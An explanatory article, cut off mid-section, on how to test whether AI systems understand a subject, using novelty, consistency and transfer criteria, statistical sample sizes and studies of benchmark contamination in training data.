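# Testing whether an AI system understands: novelty, consistency and transfer as criteria

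## What the three criteria are and why they were proposed

Researchers disagree about whether, and in what sense, an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands the material it handles. Some proposals avoid this disagreement by defining understanding in terms of what a system can do. Under these proposals, a system understands a subject if it does not simply retrieve its correct answers from its training examples (novelty), gives the same answers when the questions are reworded or translated (consistency), and still succeeds in conditions unlike those of its training (transfer).

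An ordinary test score doesn't settle whether an AI system understands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review drawing on philosophy, psychology and computer science, illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured falls, with one row for 1 second, another for 2 seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the real measurements. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

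Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who accept all these facts but disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark judges by the score and picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode judges by what is inside and picks EQUATION, because the formula shows explicitly how distance depends on time, while the table contains that relation only implicitly.

A tester can tell the systems apart without looking inside them by asking about a time that isn't in the table. If the table has rows for 2 and 3 seconds but none between, the tester can ask about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns no answer. This difference can be invisible in the total scores. Chen and colleagues give only the totals, but suppose the test has 100 inputs and 83 of them match a row. LOOK-UP then gets 83 out of 83 on the matching inputs and 0 out of 17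 on the others. EQUATION's 76 might consist of 63 out of 83 and 13 out of 17, about 76% in both groups. Adding the 17 missing rows would raise LOOK-UP's score to 100%, but it would still have no answer for any other unmeasured time.

### How a language model is trained

Anyone can read LOOK-UP's table and see what is missing. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such table. It is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the main stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives text (the training data) with a part hidden and predicts the hidden part, usually the next word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more probable. The finished model is a very long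 list of weights and doesn't include a list of the sentences that produced them.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they used to train a family of models whose training data they published in full. They pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare the models for long documents. Next came post-training, in which developers show a model worked examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, highlights reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct.

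A model can reach a right answer by memorisation or by generalisation. Memorisation means storing and retrieving a training example or a close copy of it. Generalisation means succeeding on cases that were not in the training data. Testers usually measure success with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The leading models score above 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. If the benchmark's questions were also in the training data, part of such a score may come from memorisation.

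Generalisation comes in degrees, and the idea of a distribution helps to describe them. A distribution is the range of cases that examples come from, together with how often each kind occurs. Many tests use held-out cases, which were not in the model's training data but come from the same distribution. A harder test uses a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training cases and the test cases.

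In the falling-objects example, suppose LOOK-UP is improved slightly so that, where a row is missing, it draws a straight line through the two nearest rows. Without air resistance, an object falls 19.6 metres in 2 seconds and 44.1 metres in 3, so for 2.5 seconds the improved program returns 31.9 metres, close to the correct 30.6. If the table stops at 3 seconds and a tester asks about 10, the same line gives 216 metres, but the correct distance is 490. The improved program generalises to new times inside the table's range but fails badly outside it, and a tester who used only held-out times between 1 and 3 seconds would not discover the failure.

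### Why fluent text and high scores did not settle the matter

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, noted that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. They also cited a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing. In it, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

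Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that the field still had no common definition of understanding. Freeborn (2026) proposed one in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Under this definition, a system must contain an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable link to its subject and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that today's systems often meet this standard, though in a fractured way that falls short of scientific understanding. Dr Decode would approve of looking inside the system, but Dr Benchmark would ask why the inside matters if the predictions are good.

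Without a definition of understanding, people tend to judge a system by how it talks, and this has misled them since the 1960s. Joseph Weizenbaum's Eliza, a very simple program that played a psychotherapist, persuaded users that it understood them even when they knew it was a machine. Melanie Mitchell's Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) criticizes Alan Turing's imitation game for the same reason. In the game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, so the result depends on how easily the judge is fooled.

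Tests with right and wrong answers don't need a judge, but systems can pass some of them by using shortcuts. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, and that word can change what a pronoun refers to. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", "it" is the sports car; with "slower", it is the mail truck. The winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, little better than guessing. By 2021, language models had reached about 97% on one set, roughly the human level. Mitchell attributed this to shortcuts that many of the items allowed. A model that associates sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" answers both sentences correctly without working out who passed whom.

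BERT, an early language model, is a more telling case because researchers removed the shortcut. As Mitchell and Krakauer recount, BERT came near human performance on a test that required it to choose the statement consistent with a given argument. One research group found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When researchers altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to about that of random guessing.

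BERT and the models of 2021 are long out of date, and their failures are weak evidence of what current systems can do. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the reason for distrusting a score on its own still holds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes abilities as "jagged", with excellent results on hard benchmarks but failures on some basic tasks, and it reports inconsistent outputs even for identical or similar inputs. A doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), found that small local changes to a text can still cause errors in very capable models.

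Someone who understands what a haiku is can define one, write one on any topic and sort haikus from other poems, but a teacher needs to check only a few such things. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of the many possible ways, and a good exam detects those. Nobody has shown that language models go wrong in the same limited number of ways, so a score that would be strong evidence of understanding in a student may be weak evidence in a model.

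### The "stochastic parrot"

The best-known version of the suspicion comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". On this view, the output seems coherent because human readers are disposed to find meaning and intention in any fluent text.

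This criticism is broader than an accusation of copying, though people sometimes take it as one. A system that stitches phrases together will produce plenty of sentences that nobody has written before, so novel wording doesn't show that a system is doing anything more. Bender, Gebru and colleagues do mention that users can prompt a model into revealing specific information from its training data, but they list this as a separate risk.

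They give two grounds for the charge. The first is an argument of principle that a language pairs forms with meanings, so a model trained only on the forms has no access to the meanings. No test result could persuade someone who accepts this, because every success will look like more skilful stitching of forms. The second ground is empirical. When researchers removed the spurious cues from a test, the models' apparent understanding disappeared. This finding concerns particular models, and testers can repeat the check on any later one. Training has also changed since 2021. When developers reward a model for correct mathematics and working programs, its weights depend on whether its answers were right as well as on which words tend to follow which. Researchers still dispute whether this gives the model any grasp of meaning.

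### Defining a concept by its test

Researchers in other fields have faced this problem before, and one response has been to use an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure used to test for it. The idea goes back to the American physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory reached pressures so high that every known gauge broke down, and he wondered how he could know what the pressure was. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives examples from other sciences. The chemist Lavoisier defined an element as a substance that nobody had yet decomposed further. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied rats, treated hunger as the time since the last feeding.

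Tolman's case is the closest to this one. He did not deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control and record. Two psychologists who disagreed about the inner life of rats could still agree on when a rat had last eaten. In the same way, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could agree on what each program returned for 2.5 seconds.

Philosophers raised serious objections to Bridgman's stronger statements, and these also apply to defining understanding by tests. If a concept is nothing more than its test, the test is valid by definition, and nobody can ask whether it is a good one. Yet people do ask this, and they were right to ask it about BERT's near-human score. Bridgman also held that two procedures strictly define two concepts. He considered length by ruler and length by the travel time of light to be different concepts, which could share a name only as long as their results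 agreed wherever both procedures applied. This is a problem for a definition of understanding that uses three tests, because if a model passes one and fails another, it is unclear whether it partly understands or the tests measure different things.

Later psychologists adopted a milder view of operational definitions, treating them as provisional tools for deciding which observations count as signs of the thing under study. The criteria for machine understanding are easiest to defend when read this way. A pass is then evidence of understanding, though a better test may overturn it.

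### The three criteria

The novelty criterion requires that a model's correct answers cannot be explained as retrieval of training examples. A model meets it if, for example, it gives the right distance for a fall of 2.5 seconds when nothing in its training data states or closely matches that answer. This rules out a system that has only a store of answers, as LOOK-UP does. Applying the criterion requires knowing what was in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues published their training data, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' openness about training data is limited and uneven.

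The consistency criterion requires answers to agree across wordings, languages and tasks that involve the same content. A model that answers 19.6 metres for a fall of two seconds should give the same answer for 2,000 milliseconds, and when the question is in French. The criterion is meant to rule out cases where a familiar string of words triggers the answer but a different string with the same meaning does not. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this reasoning to mathematical problems. An AI model rewrites each question without changing the numbers or the correct answer, so continued success is evidence of generalisation. Agreement alone is not enough, because a program that answers 12 metres to every question is also consistent.

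The transfer criterion requires a system to keep succeeding under conditions that differ systematically from those of training. A model trained only on falls on Earth meets this criterion if it is told that gravity on the Moon is about 1.6 metres per second squared and answers that an object there falls 3.2 metres in two seconds. The criterion is meant to detect habits that work only in familiar conditions, which can pass the other two criteria. For example, a model that associates sports cars with speed can give right answers on sentences nobody has written before, and still give them when the sentences are reworded or translated. It fails when the usual situation is reversed. In "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster", the association leads the model to answer that "it" refers to the sports car, but the right answer is the mail truck.

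EQUATION also makes errors under this criterion. If its value of g is fixed at 9.8, it wrongly returns 19.6 metres for the Moon. It is also wrong about a feather dropped in a room, whose fall depends mostly on air resistance. Chen and colleagues ask whether its successes in a vacuum justify saying that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. The feather error counts only against the broader claim.

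## Stating the claim before testing it

A tester needs a precise claim before running any test, because whether EQUATION's error about the feather matters depends on what someone has claimed for it. Chen and colleagues offer a five-step procedure: name the system, name the subject, choose a notion of understanding, match the evidence to the claim, and only then give a verdict. The procedure can be applied, for example, to the claim that AI understands chemistry.

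### Naming the system and the subject

"AI" might mean a whole class of systems, such as all large language models, or one trained model with fixed weights. It might also mean a trained model with outside help, such as web search, or the model and its helper as one unit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who prompts a model to work through a logic problem step by step. One can ask whether the model understands logic problems when it has this help, or whether the model and the person understand them jointly. The answers may differ if the person is doing the hard part.

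Whether a claim is about the trained model or the whole product affects how to test it. A chatbot that searches the web for a compound's boiling point may give the right answer when the model alone would not, so a tester interested in the model has to switch the search off. Some commercial products complicate this by passing each question to one of several models behind the scenes. Chen and colleagues suggest making the claim about whatever level researchers can examine, which may be the whole product.

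"Chemistry" needs narrowing too. A student can be good at balancing equations but bad at predicting which mixtures will explode. A tester might limit the claim to the reactions taught in a first-year university course.

### Choosing a notion of understanding

An ability-based account defines understanding as what a system can do. Chen and colleagues trace this view partly to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work on language suggests that a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) add a verifier, who judges which inputs are relevant to a subject and whether the outputs are satisfactory. The verifier can be wrong. For example, someone who can't tell English from French might watch a chatbot handle French and conclude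 that it understands English.

On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding. A model has a concept when its internal activity represents the same thing across many appearances, as when "acid", "vinegar" and "HCl" all activate a common feature. It understands the state of the world when it has learned factual connections between such features and tracks changes. It understands a principle when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a procedure.

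An obvious objection to a model-based account is that the right internals might have no effect on behavior. If a brain scan found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in someone who constantly misapplied it, few people would say that he understood it. An ability-based account is hard to apply because a tester sees only some of what a system does and has to guess at the rest.

Either account can include two further requirements. One is causal history, meaning that the system must have acquired its representations or abilities through the right connection to the subject. An image classifier may output only "class 949", but people trained it on photographs of strawberries, which is a reason to say that the class is about strawberries. The other is experience. A mother might tell her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, even though the daughter can define the word. Grading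 a system's answers cannot establish whether it meets either requirement.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal representations of anxiety's main features, another has found that the system scores excellently on tests, a third has studied its training history, and the fourth has a theory about whether it feels anything. They could accept all of each other's findings and still disagree, because each is using a different notion of understanding.

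Chen and colleagues also separate what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence of it. A temperature of 39 °C, for example, is evidence of an infection but not the infection itself. A high test score may be evidence of understanding in this sense, or understanding may consist in being able to score highly.

Whether a test score constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it matters in practice. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Suppose a tester later found the exam's questions and answers in its training data. This discovery would badly weaken the score as evidence of legal understanding, but it would change nothing if the score constituted that understanding, because the score would be the same. Most people treat the exam as evidence even for human candidates. A graduate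 who passes has usually also read cases and practised legal argument, so the score is a fair guide to abilities that the exam doesn't test directly. It may be a poorer guide for a model, which may misunderstand the law in ways that humans don't.

This problem also arises on an ability-based account, even though that account defines understanding by performance alone. The ability to predict chemical reactions covers far more reactions than any test contains. As Chen and colleagues point out, researchers who credit a model with general reasoning do not mean that it can solve the particular problems on their list. A finite test score is therefore only evidence of the ability. On a model-based account the evidence is more indirect, because the tester must infer the system's internals from its answers.

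These choices might turn the claim "AI understands chemistry" into "This version of the model, with web search off, correctly predicts the products of at least 85% of first-year reactions when asked in English." The new claim is narrower, but a tester can find out whether it is false.

### A definition by questions and scores

*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) gives an ability-based definition precise enough to calculate with. It starts from a scope, a set of questions with the probability of drawing each one. For arithmetic, the scope might be every question a computer can generate by picking two numbers up to a million and one of the four operations. The scope also includes natural rewordings of each question, so the definition partly includes the consistency criterion.

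Every answer gets a score S between 0 and 1, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham call an answer that scores 0 "ridiculous". The system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score over the scope reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7. In symbols, E[S] ≥ 0.7.
- The probability of a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit, for example 0.001. In symbols, P(S = 0) ≤ 0.001.

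The limit on ridiculous answers catches a fault that an average can hide. A model that answered 99% of questions about drug doses perfectly and recommended a lethal dose in the other 1% would have an average score of 0.99, but its rate of ridiculous answers would be ten times the limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't set the limit at zero, because people who understand a subject also have occasional strange lapses and no finite test could establish that the rate is exactly zero. They also accept "I don't know" as an answer, which scores badly for 1 + 1 but well for an unsolved problem.

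Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not understand any nontrivial subject. In one of their examples, a conversation from November 2023, ChatGPT confused the order of three events and confidently explained its wrong answers. Their verdict is now out of date. Leading models score far above 0.7 on many benchmarks, so the limit on ridiculous answers is the harder condition for them to meet, and the 2026 safety report still found failures on some basic tasks.

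### Why an explanation can replace many questions

A tester can't ask every question in an infinite scope, but a good explanation reduces the number needed. If a model answers that 37 × 24 is 888 and gives the exact procedure it used, the tester can work out what that procedure would return for any other pair of numbers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham imagine a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the model gives a correct multiplication procedure, the tester can spend every remaining question on literature. Only half the scope is still uncertain, so the margin of error on the average score is half as wide. Halving a margin normally takes four times as many questions, so each literature question is worth about four ordinary ones.

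This works only if the model used the procedure it gave and would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and accept only unambiguous procedures, such as a program or an equation. The assumptions are reasonable if the model writes a program and a computer runs it on each question.

It is much less safe to assume that a model can answer further questions about a concept because it has explained the concept correctly in ordinary words. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it that met certain constraints.

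More recent evidence is more favorable to explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether one model's explanation of an answer helped a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. This supports treating an explanation as evidence about unasked questions, but it is far from enough to justify the tester's assumption in the multiplication example, where the tester stops asking about multiplication altogether.

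### The Bhatt Conjectures

A far stricter definition comes from the security researcher Manish Bhatt. According to Bhatt (2025), in *Bhatt Conjectures*, a system understands a domain if and only if it meets two conditions for every proposition about that domain:

- U1: the system turns any truth-preserving representation of the proposition into an internal state from which it can recover whether the proposition is true.
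- U2: it still does so when the representation comes from a distribution "statistically independent of the training data", and when it faces unseen operations that depend only on the internal state, such as working out what the proposition implies.

"Water freezes at 0 °C", for example, could appear as an English sentence, speech, Braille or a line in a diagram of water's solid, liquid and gaseous states. U1 is an extreme form of the consistency criterion, and U2 combines novelty with transfer.

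No person meets Bhatt's conditions if they are read literally. A professor of chemistry who can't read Braille fails U1, and so does one who can't read Finnish. Bhatt could reply that these are failures of reading, not of chemistry, but then the definition would have to drop the word "any", and someone would have to decide which representations count. "Every proposition" is just as demanding, because the professor would have to know the truth about chemical questions that nobody has settled. In arithmetic, no computer program can meet this condition, because work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that none can decide the truth of every arithmetical statement. Zhang and colleagues warn that pessimists about language models can set a standard so high that some humans and animals fail it.

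One part of U2 is worded too weakly, because an ordinary held-out test would satisfy it. New questions drawn at random from the same source as the training data are statistically independent of that data. Bhatt evidently means a harder test, because his own example uses systematic chemical names that the model never saw in training. "Systematically different from the training data" would be better wording.

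It is also hard to decide what depends on a proposition alone. In Bhatt's example, the system starts from "All swans are birds" and should infer that a swan can fly unless it is an exception. That inference also requires knowing that most birds fly.

Bhatt concedes that testing all equivalent representations is an unsolved problem. He also calls his conditions necessary and sufficient at the start of the paper but only necessary at the end. A tester could make the idea testable by listing the permitted representations, sampling the propositions and accepting a pass rate below 100%. The result would closely resemble Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition.

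### How many questions are enough

Suppose a tester can draw chemistry questions at random from the chosen scope and mark each answer right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the score on the sample is far from the accuracy over the whole scope:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here p is the accuracy over the whole scope, p̂ is the accuracy on the sample, n is the number of questions and ε is the margin of error. For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be 0.05, and for a margin of 5 percentage points ε is 0.05. Solving for n gives

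n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8,

so the tester needs 738 questions. If the model gets 664 of them right, which is 90%, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its accuracy over the scope is between 85% and 95%. The size of the scope doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 questions are enough even for an infinite one.

A perfect score allows a tighter conclusion. The probability that a model with error rate r answers n independent questions without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 738, this probability is 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/738), or about 0.4%. At any higher error rate, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. So 738 right answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of one in 250.

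| Questions | Margin of error on accuracy (95% confidence) | Highest error rate compatible with no errors (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3.0% |
| 738 | 5.0 points | 0.4% |
| 2,952 | 2.5 points | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |

We can apply Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition to these figures. Suppose the wrong answers in the chemistry test get partial credit, so that none of them is ridiculous. The average score is then at least 0.90, which is well above the passing grade of 0.7 even after allowing for the margin of 5 points. But from 738 questions without a ridiculous answer, the tester can conclude only that the rate of ridiculous answers is below 0.4%. The limit is 0.1%, so the tester can't yet give a verdict. About 3,000 questions without a ridiculous answer would be enough. For a stricter limit of about 0.05%, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions.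 If a person has to mark each answer for $10, that test costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin of error because it holds whatever the true accuracy is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends an approximation that works well for large samples, with a margin of 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For 664 right answers out of 738, this gives 2.2 points, compared with 5 from Hoeffding's inequality. Many published scores have no margin. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing test results, warns that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

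### What the calculation assumes

Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, and tests of consistency break this assumption. If a tester asks 246 questions in three wordings each, the test has 738 items, but a model that answers correctly in one wording will probably do so in the others. In the worst case, the three answers always agree, so the test gives only as much information as 246 independent questions, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 8.7. Miller found an effect of this kind in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. When he accounted for the items being translations of the same problems, the margin of error was 1.88 times as wide, so the 2,500 items gave about as much information as 700 independent questions.

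A larger assumption is that the questions come from the scope the tester cares about. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew attention to part of this problem in February 2026 with *New Report*, which separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on the wider population. The calculation of 738 questions applies to this wider population, not to other kinds of questions.

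LOOK-UP, the program with the table of falls, is the extreme case. If a tester draws 738 questions at random from the times in its table, it can get them all right, and the tester can correctly conclude that its error rate on such questions is below 0.4%. But it has no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table. Likewise, if a language model's training data included published exams, its score on questions drawn from them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, which is the doubt behind the novelty criterion.

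The transfer criterion addresses the related concern that the mix of questions in use will differ from the mix in the test. Suppose a model gets 95% of familiar kinds of chemistry question right and 50% of unfamiliar kinds. If 80% of the test questions are familiar, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. In a laboratory where half the questions are unfamiliar, its accuracy is 72.5%. Asking a hundred times as many test questions would shrink the margin of error from 5 points to half a point, but the estimate would still be 86%. The tester could draw 738 questions from each group and report two scores, but would need to know what was in the training data to tell the groups apart.

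## Checking whether the answers were in the training data

To apply the novelty criterion to a language model, a tester has to search trillions of words of training data or, if the developer keeps the data private, look for indirect signs of what it contained. Researchers call it contamination when the training data includes test questions or material close to them.

### Searching for the same words

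The simplest check is to search the training data for an exact copy of each test question, and it still catches serious mistakes. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data that Ettinger and colleagues published for the Olmo 3 family of models. In the reinforcement learning data, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, probably because it was being trained on the test questions. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

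An exact search misses a question if a single word has changed, so most developers look for shared runs of words. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and Anthropic used runs of 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Take the question "Ignoring air resistance, how far does an object fall from rest in 2.5 seconds?" It has 14 words, so it contains two runs of 13, and both include "object". If the training data contain the same question about an apple, a 13-word filter finds nothing. A filter for shorter runs would catch the apple version, but it would also flag many unrelated physics homework questions.

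Neither search finds a question that someone has completely rephrased. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) lists other material that searches can miss, including fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions and synthetic variants.

### Searching for the same meaning

A stronger check uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

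cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of the short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

Two texts can have similar embeddings just because they are about the same topic, so the tester passes the closest pairs to a judge, usually another language model. The judge decides whether the training item is a semantic duplicate of the test item, meaning that it is worded differently but contains what is needed to solve the test item.

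In one pair that Spiesberger and colleagues found, a test question and a training item pose the same problem in very different words. The test question, from a benchmark of short Python exercises called MBPP, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The training item asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of whole numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second. For example, the string 1001000 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, and the largest sum is 4, from the last six numbers.

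The team embedded a random 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its main post-training datasets, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each programming problem, they took 100 close matches from each dataset. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge every pair and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the flagged ones. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions.

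Developers' usual filters remove very few of these duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared runs of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The filters may do better on raw data. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so the duplicates that are easiest to catch may have been removed before the search began.

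The prevalence figures also depend on the judge. When the team checked Gemini 3 Flash against their own labels for 190 pairs, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, so they call their figures lower bounds. But false alarms can greatly inflate the figures, because a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its 100 matches is judged a duplicate. A judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of pairs, with independent errors, would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of completely clean problems. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in some categories, though the second judge should have removed many of these.

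This objection doesn't affect the MBPP result, since about 90% of its problems had a duplicate as their single closest match. The corresponding figure for CodeForces was only 28%, so the 76% is less certain. But searching the remaining 99% of the pre-training data would probably turn up more duplicates.

### Training a model on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect. They split benchmarks in half, trained a small Olmo 3 model a little further (fine-tuned it) on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples.

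The clearest result came from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. The team used its 250 murder mysteries, in which the model has to name the killer. The model scored 66.0% before fine-tuning. After training on exact copies of 125 mysteries, it scored 87.9% on those and 87.3% on the 125 unseen ones. A model that had only memorised the killers' names would have improved only on the mysteries it had seen. The team also generated new stories from the logical structure of the old ones, and training on these semantic duplicates raised scores just as much. Training on the closest non-duplicate matches in Olmo 3's data left the score between 65% and 69%, so text on a similar topic was not enough to produce the improvement.

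Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalisation" if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. They paired each benchmark with a control, a different benchmark meant to test similar abilities. The table shows accuracy before and after training on semantic duplicates, using the most heavily altered stories for MuSR and paraphrased puzzles for ZebraLogic.

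| Benchmark | Before | After, seen half | After, unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |

Two of the controls stayed flat, but both are weak. On TrueDetective, the model scored barely above the roughly 24% expected from random guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, not logic puzzles, and ZebraLogic scores hardly rose, so there was little gain to transfer. HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, is the only control that was both similar to its benchmark and easy enough for the model, and accuracy on it rose by almost 12 points. The MBPP gain was therefore not shallow by the team's own definition, but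 it is unclear whether the MuSR gain was. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend controls on which a model scores well above chance.

Training on nothing but duplicates also exaggerates what happens in practice, so the team tried a more realistic dose. Among the 0.1% of training items closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, which makes 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 items. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, three models had these scores on the mysteries they had not seen:

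| Model | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on unseen mysteries. For Olmo 3, part of this gain comes from a decline in the comparison model's score, which had been 57.4% after five passes. The amount of duplication was also only partly realistic. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common online, while the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because they duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The experiment shows that this much duplication can raise scores on unseen questions, but not that it has raised any published MuSR score.

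### Writing new questions

Outsiders can't run any of these searches on a model whose training data are private. Some researchers instead look for traces of a benchmark inside the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a test of this kind but notes that the test needs access to the model's internal activity, so it doesn't work on closed models. For closed models, the paper recommends an alternative that can detect contamination only at the level of a whole benchmark file.

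A tester can also write new questions that resemble the old ones and see whether the score falls. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and called the set GSM1k.

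The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. Fourteen people given 15 minutes on each set solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets.

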